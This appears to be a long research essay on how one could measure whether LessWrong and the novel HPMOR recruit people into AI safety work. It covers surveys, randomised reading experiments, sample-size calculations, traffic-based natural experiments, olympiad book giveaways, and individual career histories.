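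Knowing that Ann moved first doesn't help, and neither does controlling for what Ben was doing in 2020, because the trait still affects what he does next. Some researchers had hoped to detect influence by looking at one-sided friendships. If Ben names Ann as a friend but she doesn't name him, influence should make him follow her more than she follows him. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks without any influence and got the same lopsided pattern.

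Even with a record of every friendship and career move in the rationalist community, a researcher could not tell how much of the clustering came from influence. To do that, the researcher would have to measure the traits that draw these people together, make strong assumptions about those traits, or find cases where it was random who met whom.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Machine learning researchers would make a better comparison group than effective altruists, because they have the skills for technical safety work and most of them work on other things. A survey that recorded both what they had read and whether they would work on safety could compare readers with non-readers who have similar skills.

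AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers people inside and outside the field, with about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. However, the company recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so there were hardly any non-readers in either group. The groups also differed a great deal in gender and age. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers and by about two to one among the effective altruists, and most of the researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were older. Anyone using effective altruists as a comparison group would have to adjust for such differences before comparing reading habits.

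Other surveys reached people outside these communities, and *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* brings several of them together. In the summer of 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers. Those who had thought more about AI that could match people at most tasks also thought a terrible outcome more likely, and more often wanted society to put more effort into safety research. Thinking about the subject may have alarmed them, or they may have thought about it more because they were already alarmed. Sympathy for alignment work was higher among researchers with at most five years' experience and among those who had studied in North America. A fair comparison of readers with non-readers would have to match them on experience and place of study.

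Vael Gates came closer to asking the right two questions in interviews with nearly 100 AI researchers. Only 39% had heard of AI alignment. When Gates asked whether they would work on it, some said they would or that they had already tried, while others felt unqualified or thought the subject needed more literature first. Having heard of alignment is a poor proxy for having read LessWrong, since a researcher could have learned the term from a colleague or a conference paper. Still, asking whether researchers would work on alignment is more useful than asking about risk, because a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and have no intention of changing jobs.

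A third survey, by the nonprofit AI Safety Support in early 2021, asked people what kept them from working on AI safety. Its organiser estimated that half the answers came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The respondents were already interested enough to fill in a questionnaire on the subject, so they could explain what stops interested people from entering the field. Hardly any of them could show what people do if they never come across the ideas.

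## Experiments that assign the reading by chance

Nobody has measured how interested LessWrong's readers were in AI before they found the site. If a coin toss decides who reads it, researchers don't need that measurement, because people who were already interested in AI will be split about equally between readers and non-readers. So will people with any other trait, including traits no researcher has thought of.

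In the invented example of 100,000 students, readers entered the field at 33 times the rate of non-readers even though the site had no effect. If a coin toss had instead decided which half of the students read the site, each half would have had about 1,000 keen students and about 125 entrants. The numbers of entrants in the two halves would rarely differ by more than about 30 by chance, so a much larger gap would have to come from the site.

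Selection can still bias the results. Some people won't read what the researcher assigns them, and if she excludes them from the study, the remaining readers will be the keen ones. She should therefore compare everyone she assigned the reading with everyone she didn't, whether or not they read it. Others will drop out before the last questionnaire, and those who stay may be the ones who liked the reading.

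### Five essays on Slate Star Codex

In September 2016 Scott Alexander was trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wondered whether someone else's essay was already more persuasive. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), he asked his readers to help him find out, and he especially wanted help from people who thought the subject was stupid.

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people were assigned one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk: one from the blog Wait But Why, one by Lyle Cantor, one by Michael Cohen, and a draft by Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex. The fifth, the control, was an essay by Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation. Seventy percent of participants said they finished their essay.

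Alexander had chosen his main question beforehand, which asked participants to rate their overall concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. The average answer rose by 0.5 points after the reading. The AI essays did significantly better than the control but did not differ significantly from one another. The 0.5-point rise is a change from before to after the reading, whereas the effect of the essays is the gap between their readers and Carroll's. All five groups ended with averages between 5 and 6, so that gap was less than a point. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

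Readers also became somewhat more inclined to think that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8 out of 10). Their average rating on whether human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years stayed at 7.3.

One commenter suspected that people who like Alexander might have given higher ratings to be polite, since participants could easily tell whether their essay was meant to alarm them. Alexander had tried to guard against this by collecting ratings beforehand from only about half the sample, so that the others had no earlier answer to raise. The two halves gave similar results, but that doesn't fully answer the objection, because a polite reader can inflate a rating without having given an earlier one. The commenter asked whether the result would hold if someone "less beloved" ran the study, and as far as I can tell that is still a fair question.

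Another commenter pointed out that 3,627 people took the first survey but only 2,347 took the second, a loss of 35%. If readers who found an AI essay irritating were more likely to drop out, the effect after a month would seem to have lasted better than it did.

The bigger limitation is that everyone in the experiment already read a rationalist blog. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate about AI risk, and 60% knew it at least fairly well. Alexander therefore measured the effect of one more essay on people who may have already read dozens. The 38% with only "a little familiarity" moved by 0.8 points, which he didn't consider very different from 0.5 given the smaller sample. Someone who has never read anything about AI risk might move much further, or might stop reading early.

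### Headlines, articles and chatbots

Later experiments studied people with no connection to the rationalist community. The largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), comprised three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, according to the abstract quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more throughout.

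So even a headline can change an answer, though it may not move many people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. This matters a great deal to a campaign for new laws but less to the claim about LessWrong, because a site can fail to interest nearly everyone and still supply a small field with recruits.

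Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave American adults packets of articles to read between January and May 2026. Four packets were neutral explainers. The fifth, which the team called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms, and 97 people who read it passed the comprehension test. Their opinion of AI's effect on society worsened, and their answers were about 147,000 times more likely if there was a real change than if there was none. They also had less faith in safety testing, but the questions before and after reading were worded differently, which may explain some of the shift. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to existential risk.

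Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random but compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, so this result does not benefit from the random assignment. Someone could still use the team's published data to compare the Doomsday readers with the other four groups.

A before-and-after survey with no control group has the same weakness, because people who have just sat through a talk or an explainer know what the organiser hopes to hear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes one such survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, which examined how changes in people's answers varied with their prior familiarity with the subject. *Effective AI Outreach*, which argues for a mass movement on AI safety, reports that short explainers raised concern in a pilot with 100 people. A control group that sat through something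 else would show how much knowing the organiser's hopes affects people's answers.

There is little evidence on AI researchers, the audience of most interest. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, got 111 responses, and randomly gave each participant one of four texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance.

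Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are hard to shift. I don't think the data can support that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they divided evenly. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is roughly a full point on Field's five-point scale. Using each person's earlier answers as well would make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the study could easily have missed an effect the size of Alexander's.

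Conversations with a chatbot may work better than articles, since a chatbot can answer each person's own objections. *Just the Facts* (2026) studies conversations in which an AI tries to talk people out of a conspiracy theory, and includes a control group who chat with the AI about something irrelevant, such as cats versus dogs. The control group shows how far extreme answers would have drifted back towards the average anyway. Researchers could easily copy this design with AI risk as the topic. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the most effective conversations in the institute's persuasion experiments were long and full of information, but cautions that it is unclear how many people would choose to have them outside a study. LessWrong's keenest readers are unusual in having chosen to spend hundreds of hours on something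 similar.

### From an answer to a career

None of these experiments on AI risk followed people to see whether they applied for a course or changed jobs. A March 2026 trial by the nonprofit Social Change Lab came a little closer. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to learn about different AI harms and measured their "willingness to act", though people often don't do what they say they are willing to do.

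A career change needs several more steps. Suppose an essay makes 100 of every 1,000 readers much more worried. Of those 100, 20 look for something to do about it, five apply for a fellowship, and one ends up with a job in the field. These numbers are invented but not especially pessimistic. With them, the essay has an effect of 10 percentage points on worry in a survey, but only 0.1 percentage points on careers.

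Averages make it harder still to infer career changes from changes in concern. Average concern rises by half a point if every reader becomes slightly more worried, but also if one reader in ten rises by five points and the rest don't change. The second case would probably produce far more careers. Alexander looked at people whose concern had risen by three points or more, but only to see which essays they had read.

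An experiment that assigns essays will also miss people whom LessWrong recruits by introducing them to others in the field rather than by changing their minds.

Researchers can at least measure whether participants give time or money. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which people talked either to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised substantially more. An experiment on AI risk could offer people the same choice with an AI safety charity, or count how many of them start a free course. About one in seven of BlueDot's alumni now work full time in the field, but people who needed a nudge to sign up are likely to be less committed than those who came by themselves, so 70 extra people finishing the course would probably mean fewer than ten extra careers.

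### How many people a test needs

Suppose we want to measure careers directly. Let p₁ be the share of people who enter AI safety work without the reading and p₂ the share who enter with it. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

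If 0.1% of ordinary science students would enter the field without being offered a book, and the offer raises that to 0.3%, the bracket is about 0.004 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so n is about 7,800. For a selective camp that raises entry from 10% to 20%, the bracket is 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, so n is about 200.

| Experiment | Enter without it | Enter with it | People per group |
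|---|---|---|---|
| Book offered to ordinary students | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 |
| Same book, but only half of them read it | 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| Selective camp, large effect | 10% | 20% | 200 |
| Selective camp, smaller effect | 10% | 15% | 680 |

The book experiment needs so many people because so few of them would enter AI safety work. With 7,800 in each group, we would expect about eight entrants in one group and 23 in the other, so the result would depend on about 31 people. A more cautious formula, suited to such small counts, gives about 8,800 per group.

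In the second row, half the people offered the book don't read it. The effect on those who read it is still 0.2 percentage points, and the researcher can calculate this by dividing the difference between the groups (0.1 points) by the share who read the book because of the offer (a half). But the experiment has to be three times as big. It would have to be bigger still if people in the other group found the book by themselves, as they easily could with HPMOR, which is free online.

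### Lotteries for camps and courses

Camps and courses that turn applicants away can run such an experiment with little extra work. Staff would accept the applicants they are sure they want, reject those they are sure they don't, and draw lots among the rest. Years later, someone would compare what the winners and losers of the draw are doing. Economists have long used admission lotteries at oversubscribed schools in the same way.

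If a camp drew lots among 20 borderline applicants for its last ten places each year, it would need 20 years to collect 200 winners and 200 losers. Ten camps that pooled their draws would need only two years, but it would then take perhaps a decade for the teenagers to start work. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, and the strongest applicants may be so determined that the camp makes no difference to them.

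Some applicants who lose the lottery will go to a rival programme, which makes the measured effect smaller. The experiment is still useful to a donor who wants to know what this camp adds to everything else on offer.

80,000 Hours had to assume what share of BlueDot alumni's careers the courses were responsible for, and chose a tenth. A lottery could also test that figure. If the true share were half, entry would have been about 7% without the courses instead of 14%, and a lottery with 290 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting the difference. If it were a tenth, the lottery would need about 9,000 people in each group, more than BlueDot's total number of alumni when 80,000 Hours made its estimate. A lottery of realistic size could therefore refute the highest estimates but couldn't distinguish a modest effect from none.

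These draws test camps and courses, not LessWrong. To test the site's essays, a course could randomly assign its accepted students to one of two reading lists that make the same arguments, one taken from LessWrong and the other from textbooks and academic papers. It could then count how many in each group apply for jobs or fellowships. This would show whether LessWrong's presentation of the arguments makes people who have already signed up more likely to apply, which is a narrower question than whether the site brings people into AI safety work.

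### HPMOR for olympiad winners

Something close to the book experiment has already happened, but without assigning the books by chance. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report, managers of this EA fund recommended $28,000 to give copies of HPMOR to students at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers would give them as prizes to about 650 participants, at $43 each. A private donor paid for the gift before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, had decided whether to approve this one.

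Habryka, then one of the fund's managers, wrote the case for the grant. He said that a substantial number of the community's top people had come in through HPMOR, including some of that round's grantees and some of the people who chose them. He also thought olympiad students were unusually able and still young enough to change direction. The first argument is based only on people who joined the community, so it doesn't show how many mathematically gifted teenagers read and enjoyed HPMOR but never joined, or how many of those who joined would have done so without it.

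Neither the fund nor the donor seems to have published any follow-up of the students. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed the fund's grants from that period and judged 11 of 23 at least as successful as expected, but publicly described only two of them, neither of which was the HPMOR gift. One had paid for videos about AI safety. Sempere could count the views but wrote that the videos' value probably depended on whether they produced researchers or donors, which was uncertain and hard to measure.

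A separate, larger giveaway took place in Russia, and no EA money funded the printing. Mikhail Samin printed 21,000 copies of the novel in Russian after a crowdfunding campaign and sent 11,000 of them to the backers, according to *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*. From December 2022 he also sent copies to winners of science olympiads. Samin (2025) reported in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that about 1,500 winners had received a copy by January 2025, including more than 60 medalists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Delivery cost about $5 a copy.

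Samin had contact details for all 1,500 but had done almost nothing with them for lack of time. The only follow-up was an email about the Atlas Fellowship to some who were still at school, and a couple of them became fellows. *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?*, an update from May 2026, adds that over half of those who rated the book gave it 10 out of 10. People who loved a book are probably more likely to rate it, and the ratings don't show what anyone did next.

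Two olympiad medalists disagreed about whether this was worthwhile in *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum*. One had got into AI safety partly because of reading HPMOR ten years earlier and thought contacting the winners was an extremely reasonable plan. The other didn't think medalists were such a useful audience and saw no value in giving the novel to potential researchers. Samin's impression was that nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety had come in because of HPMOR. If that's right, the novel may matter far more in Russia than elsewhere, but the impression is based on people who entered the field, not on everyone who read the novel.

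Even a careful survey of the 1,500 winners couldn't show whether the novel brought people into AI safety, because all of them had asked for it, some after already reading it. Winners who didn't ask would make a poor comparison group. Samin could still run a useful experiment by emailing a random half of the list an introduction to AI risk and an offer of a call. This would test the effect of the email rather than the novel. If 1% of the winners would otherwise enter the field, 750 people in each half would be just about enough to detect a rise to 3%.

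To test the novel's effect, someone would have to offer it to a random half of new winners who hadn't asked for it. In May 2026, 5,500 copies were left. Winners from the same school or team would lend each other the book, so randomizing whole schools or teams would be better, although that requires more students.

### Objections to recruiting teenagers

Some people are uneasy about offering a persuasive book to schoolchildren who didn't ask for one. Samin's plan to contact existing readers has already drawn criticism. A commenter on *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* wrote that the plan "screams 'cult tactic'" because it meant picking out high-value people and getting them to help the community. Samin replied that capable people should have the chance to learn about what is probably the most important problem humanity has faced, and to work on it if they decide to.

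That is a good defence of telling people about AI risk, but a weaker one of doing so through a Harry Potter novel. Samin agreed that most of the book's impact comes from "a fun attraction to adjacent ideas" rather than from what it communicates, and a fifteen-year-old can't easily weigh an argument nobody has presented to her. But teachers and companies often give inspiring books to gifted children, and few people object when the aim is to produce more physicists. The applicants for the 2019 grant proposed including a leaflet about EA and rationality with the novel, which would at least have told the students where the book came from.

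Habryka raised the question of minors himself. He wrote that anyone trying to change the course of minors' lives should respect their autonomy and avoid putting them under social pressure they haven't yet learned to handle. He was reassured because the gift would go through the olympiads, which have long experience of protecting children. Their involvement covers the prize-giving well enough, but not the camps and meetups that a student who liked the book might attend later. I think the risk of pressure is mostly there, where she would be surrounded by adults who want her to work on their problem.

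Other critics of the grant worried about the fund's reputation, or asked why anyone would try to interest students in effective altruism with HPMOR, a novel that hardly mentions it. Defenders answered that the organisers had read the book and were keen to give it out, and that the aim wasn't to recruit the winners into effective altruism. If so, counting how many winners joined would still be a fair test of whether HPMOR brings people into AI safety, but not of whether the gift achieved its aim.

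One objection to drawing lots is that it deliberately withholds something possibly valuable from half of the students. But when there are fewer books or places than students, some have to go without anyway, and a draw among closely matched students is at least as fair as a guess by staff. Following teenagers for ten years without their consent and their parents' is harder to justify. To get consent, researchers would have to explain what they are studying, which might itself prompt students to consider AI safety. If both groups get the same explanation, the comparison between them stays fair, but both may enter the field more often than they would have without the study.

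## Changes in the site and in AI's fame as natural experiments

LessWrong's readership has risen and fallen over the years, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how many people wanted to work on AI safety. Nobody has randomly assigned people to read the site, but these changes can serve as natural experiments. If LessWrong recruits people, the number entering the field should fall some time after readership falls and rise some time after it recovers. The comparison is fair only if whatever changed the readership didn't also change people's interest in AI or open another way into the field.

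It is unclear how long after a change to look for its effect on who enters AI safety work. Habryka gives a figure of three to four years in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, but that is the time from first reading LessWrong to contributing to it, and a job in AI safety can come sooner or much later. According to a reply under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, people often go from getting engaged to doing useful work in under a year, though someone who finds HPMOR at fourteen may need ten years.

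Such varied delays spread any effect over several years, which makes it harder to detect. Suppose the site gains half as many new readers as usual for two years, and recruits enter AI safety work one to eight years after they start reading, with equal numbers at each delay. In any later year, at most two of the eight yearly groups of readers supplying recruits would be half their normal size, so arrivals through the site would never fall by more than an eighth.

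### The slump of the mid-2010s

According to *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, use of the site declined from early 2012 until a small upswing in late November 2016, when an effort to revive it began. Rice's *LessWrong analytics post* gives the daily figures. Between October 2012 and October 2016, page views fell by 63%, from about 807,000 to 295,000, and visits fell by 47%, from 310,000 to 165,000. Pages per visit also fell, from 2.6 to 1.8, which may mean that the most devoted readers left first.

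These figures also show that LessWrong has grown less than is usually thought. It had about 32,000 page views a day in April 2012, twice the peak of "more than 15,000" reported in the site's own history. The 2025 figure of 60,000 a day is therefore nearly double the 2012 level, rather than four times as high.

People who read LessWrong during its slump should have entered the field between about 2017 and 2021, but the field grew roughly tenfold around then, from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to about 400 in 2022. This is evidence against LessWrong's traffic having controlled the supply of recruits, though a smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The field was gaining about 70 people a year. If the site normally supplied a fifth of them, halving that number would have meant seven fewer recruits a year, and the total would often vary that much by chance.

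Alexander and other writers had taken readers with them to their own blogs, so exposure to rationalist writing fell less than exposure to the site. Meanwhile, funders and student groups were opening new routes into AI safety work.

Page views are also a poor measure of how many potential recruits the site reached. None of the 20 most viewed posts of that period argues that AI is dangerous. The top one, "Don't Get Offended", had 681,000 views, and a commenter noticed that it ranked high on Google for that phrase. For "How to Be Happy", another popular post, nearly nine in ten visits that began on the page's main address ended there. The site could have lost many such visitors without losing any future AI researchers.

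The end of HPMOR makes a cleaner natural experiment because its date depended on when Yudkowsky finished writing it. LessWrong had about 8,500 visits a day in the first half of February 2015, 10,500 in the first half of March, as the last chapters came out, and 8,200 in the first half of April. That was only about 29,000 extra visits over the two weeks in March, many of them presumably by people who already knew the site. If one in 10,000 of those extra visits led to a career in AI safety, the surge would have produced about three such careers.

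Comparing people by age might work better. Someone born in 1992 turned 20 near the old site's peak, and someone born in 1996 turned 20 near its low point. If the site recruited heavily, the ratio of older to younger people from these two groups should be higher in AI safety than in machine learning as a whole. But the younger group had more courses and student groups to choose from, which could hide the difference.

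### The relaunch and the rush of 2023

Habryka reports that activity on LessWrong grew four- to fivefold on almost all measures between 2017 and 2024. The field also grew quickly, to about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. A gateway effect would produce this pattern, but so would a general rise in interest in AI that drew people to both the site and the field. In addition, the people who relaunched the site wanted more work on AI risk, and some of them, along with their funders, were promoting such work in other ways at the same time.

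Many of the site's measures peaked in 2023. Habryka attributes this largely to ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, and to Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities", a June 2022 catalogue of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and his March 2023 article in TIME. ChatGPT would have sent people towards AI safety even if LessWrong had closed. In spring 2023, the site's staff wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that the many new users seemed to come for "interest in discussing AI" more than for rationalist standards of argument. That seems to fit the meeting-place explanation, in which interest in AI leads people to the site.

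The collapse of FTX in November 2022, by contrast, damaged effective altruism's reputation for reasons unrelated to AI. Habryka thinks LessWrong lost some traffic as a result, though much less than 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum did. The collapse could have been a natural experiment on how much the field depended on EA if ChatGPT had not come out less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. Yearly totals can't separate the two effects.

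The staff's response to the newcomers may be a more useful natural experiment than the rush. The staff planned to tighten moderation, so a middling first post accepted in March 2023 might have been rejected a few months later. Researchers could compare the later careers of people who wrote similar first posts just before and just after the change. This would test whether taking part in LessWrong affects people's careers, but not whether reading it does, because people whose posts are rejected can still read everything.

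### Visitors sent by chatbots

Google's traffic counter showed almost twice as many users in 2025 as in 2024. Habryka warns that AI agents browsing the site probably made the increase look about twice as large as it was. His rough figure of 3 million users for 2024, compared with 4.2 million for 2025, implies a rise of about 40%.

Some of the new visitors came because a chatbot had recommended the site. Lightcone estimates that there are hundreds to thousands of these referrals a day. A thousand a day would be 365,000 a year, a sizeable part of the 1.2 million extra users. These referrals also brought many machine-written posts that moderators had to reject. The number of promising newcomers therefore probably grew much less than the traffic.

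Chatbots could eventually provide a good natural experiment. A company might release a new version that sends people to LessWrong more often than the old one did. Because the release date has nothing to do with any particular user's interest in AI safety, researchers could compare people who asked similar questions before and after it. On Habryka's timescale, though, most of the readers who arrived in 2025 won't be contributing until 2028 or 2029.

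### One post in April 2022

In a comment quoted in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, John Wentworth guessed that "Death With Dignity" was the main reason most newcomers entered alignment research over the following year. His guess is unusually easy to test because he gives a cause, a date and a size. He says newcomers told him things like "I thought the MIRI folks were on it". People who say that had heard of MIRI before they read the post, so the post may have pushed them to act on a worry they already had.

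Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey allows a rough check of Wentworth's guess. Its answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. If these were spread evenly over the three years, a quarter of respondents would have been influenced mainly in the last nine months of 2022, after the post came out. A majority of that quarter is more than 12.5% of all respondents. But only 11% put any of Yudkowsky's writing among their top four influences when they answered without a list to choose from, and another 4% named LessWrong, for a total of at most 15%. Wentworth's guess could hold only if nearly all of these people had that one post in mind, rather than HPMOR, the Sequences or the rest of the site.

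The check isn't decisive. The survey went to people already doing promising work, and someone who started in late 2022 was less likely to be among them. It also covered policy and other risks, while Wentworth was talking about alignment research. The post still looks unlikely to have moved a majority, though it may well have moved dozens of people. Wentworth mentored researchers at MATS and wrote on LessWrong, so the newcomers he met were probably more devoted to the site than most.

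Dated applications to training programmes would be stronger evidence. If most of that year's entrants would not have come without the post, more than twice as many people entered as would have otherwise. A programme that could have expected 50 applications in a round should have received over 100, and even a rough count would show an increase that large.

| Main cause | When applications rise | Who the extra applicants are |
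|---|---|---|
| "Death With Dignity" | April and May 2022 | Mostly people who already read LessWrong |
| ChatGPT | From December 2022 | Many who had never read about AI risk |
| New money and programmes | When a programme opens or advertises | People from wherever it recruits |

April and May 2022 matter most, because "List of Lethalities" followed in June. Some readers reacted quickly enough to show up in those months, such as the future Lightcone employee described earlier, who asked about a job within two days. A rise that began only in December would refute Wentworth's guess. A rise in April followed by an unusually quiet 2023 would suggest that the post led people to come sooner who would have come anyway.

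Programmes that ran at the time, such as MATS, could compare these dates with their own records. They should count applications rather than places filled, since the number of places depends on funding. They should also compare each round with the same season in earlier years, because students tend to apply for summer programmes in spring.

### Comparing languages

Researchers could use translations to separate the effect of rationalist writing from that of AI's fame. ChatGPT reached many countries within months, but HPMOR or the Sequences may be translated into one language years before another. After the first translation, researchers would measure how much entry into AI safety rose among speakers of that language, then subtract the rise over the same years among speakers of the language still without a translation. This would remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

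Suppose 2 of 400 olympiad medallists from one country entered the field before a translation appeared, and 8 of the next 400 did afterwards. In a similar country without a translation, the number rose from 2 to 5. The estimated effect is (8 − 2) − (5 − 2), or three people. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so a real study would have to pool medallists from many countries or many years.

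Russian is the obvious language to start with, given Samin's impression that nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety came in through HPMOR. But volunteers tend to translate a book where it already has fans, so local interest may partly explain the translation. Many gifted students also read English, which would make the book's effect look smaller than it is. And since people often move abroad to work on AI, researchers should group them by first language rather than by country of residence.

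### Other ways in since 2023

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a shift since 2023 towards people meeting AI safety directly rather than through effective altruism. This is the impression of a grantmaker who talks to many newcomers, not a count. It fits the number of new introductions to AI safety, which include *AI 2027*, 80,000 Hours' video channel AI in Context, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The *AI 2027* website alone had more visitors in 2025 than LessWrong. Coefficient Giving's team for recruiting and training people gave away over $150 million that year, nearly fifty times what Lightcone spent from donations.

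Some of these rivals have close ties to LessWrong. Lightcone built the websites for both *AI 2027* and the book, and Scott Alexander worked on *AI 2027*. Habryka gives Lightcone about 30% of the credit for the impact of *AI 2027*, while the *AI 2027* team puts it nearer 15%. Someone who reads the book, takes a course and never opens LessWrong counts as a non-reader in any survey, though the book might not exist if Yudkowsky had never built an audience on the site.

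If the field keeps growing while the share of newcomers who arrive through LessWrong stays flat or falls, as it has in the EA Survey, the field can grow without the site. The site could still be bringing in some people who would otherwise have done something else. A donor deciding whether to keep the site open should look for those people and give less weight to what it achieved in 2012.

The recent growth is weak evidence about the years from 2010 to 2018. In 2012, a curious student couldn't yet read *AI 2027* or take a BlueDot course, and the field was so small that ten recruits would have made a visible difference. Some of them may have gone on to found the programmes that now recruit without the site's help. In that case, LessWrong's share would have shrunk because its early recruits succeeded, but it would also have shrunk if the site had never recruited anyone and other routes had grown.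 Yearly totals are consistent with both explanations. The evidence would have to come from how each of the few dozen people already working on AI safety by 2017 entered the field.

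## Tracing how particular researchers and funders arrived

Only a few dozen people worked on AI safety in 2017, and a handful of donors paid for most of their work, so there are too few cases for statistical analysis to be much use. Political scientists have the same problem when they study wars and revolutions, and one method they use is process tracing. A researcher puts the events of a single case in order, works out what evidence she would expect to find if each explanation were true, and then looks for it.

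### Two kinds of clue

The gateway account of a person's career can be true only if she came across LessWrong before she decided on AI safety work, her plans changed afterwards, and no other route was about to lead her to the same work. Political scientists call a check on a required fact a hoop test. Failing the test rules an account out, but passing proves little, because rival accounts can usually pass too.

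Other facts would be surprising unless the gateway account were true, such as a 2012 email in which a student turns down a job at a bank and names the essay that changed her mind. Political scientists call this kind of evidence a smoking gun. Finding it would strongly support the account, but failing to find it is only weak evidence against it, because most people never write such an email.

Bayes' theorem turns this into arithmetic:

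odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if the site recruited her ÷ chance if it didn't).

Suppose a researcher first gives the gateway account a 40% chance. She then learns that the student read LessWrong before choosing a career. The account requires this, but perhaps 70% of other readers in the field did the same, so the chance rises only to 49%. Next she looks for the email. If 20% of people whom the site recruited would have left one, against 1% of everyone else, finding it raises the chance to 95%, and not finding it lowers the chance to 43%. All these inputs are guesses, but to write them down the researcher has to decide how surprising each clue would be.

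Multiplying clues like this works only if they are independent. Three remarks by one person about her own past should count as little more than one, because someone who has come to believe a tidy story will repeat it every time. Job offers, emails and application forms from the time are better evidence.

### Researchers who have told their stories

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes the histories of nine people who now do or support AI safety work. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote his own. He read HPMOR at 14 and through it found LessWrong and effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, a summer camp on reasoning, and at Cambridge he made friends in the EA group. He still expected to go into finance, and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". In his second year, a careers call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to try the work before deciding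 whether to do it for life. After graduating in 2020 he nearly joined the trading firm Jane Street, but instead did three AI safety internships in a year and then took a job at Anthropic.

Nanda's story passes the hoop tests for order, since he read HPMOR first, was planning another career, and mentions no earlier interest in AI. But after several years of reading he still planned to go into finance, so the essays alone didn't bring him into AI safety. They may still have been necessary, if they led him to the camp and made the EA group more appealing.

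How much credit HPMOR deserves depends on what he would have done at Cambridge without it. Suppose he had a 60% chance of joining the EA group anyway, and a 50% chance of going from there into AI safety. He would then have had a 30% chance of entering the field without the novel, which would deserve credit for the other 70% of his career. If the two chances were 90% and 80%, it would deserve credit for 28%. His case best fits a gateway with several steps, but acceleration, in which the novel only made him enter the field sooner, fits almost as well.

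Ryan Kidd directs MATS, the mentoring programme for new researchers. He read HPMOR and LessWrong in high school but didn't expect advanced AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism (EA) around 2020. By then he was doing a physics PhD in Queensland and helping to run the university's EA group. He had gone from worrying about climate change to worrying about nuclear winter, and he turned to AI after reading *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Kidd ranks the EA group as his most important influence, followed by the book, a 2022 workshop called Icecone, and HPMOR.

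A simple gateway account fails for Kidd, because years passed between his reading HPMOR and the belief that changed his plans. Selection fits better, since a teenager who enjoys HPMOR may be the kind of person who later joins an EA group. The novel could also have been a delayed gateway. Kidd says it taught him "heroic responsibility", the idea of answering for an outcome even if nobody gave you the job, and that may have made him readier to act on Ord's book.

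Marius Hobbhahn doesn't mention LessWrong in his account of how he came to AI safety. In his first week of university in 2015, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, and in 2022 a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund meant he no longer had to worry about money. He joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He may never have read HPMOR, but the novel could still have contributed to Apollo indirectly if Kidd wouldn't have ended up running MATS without it and nobody else would have run MATS as well.

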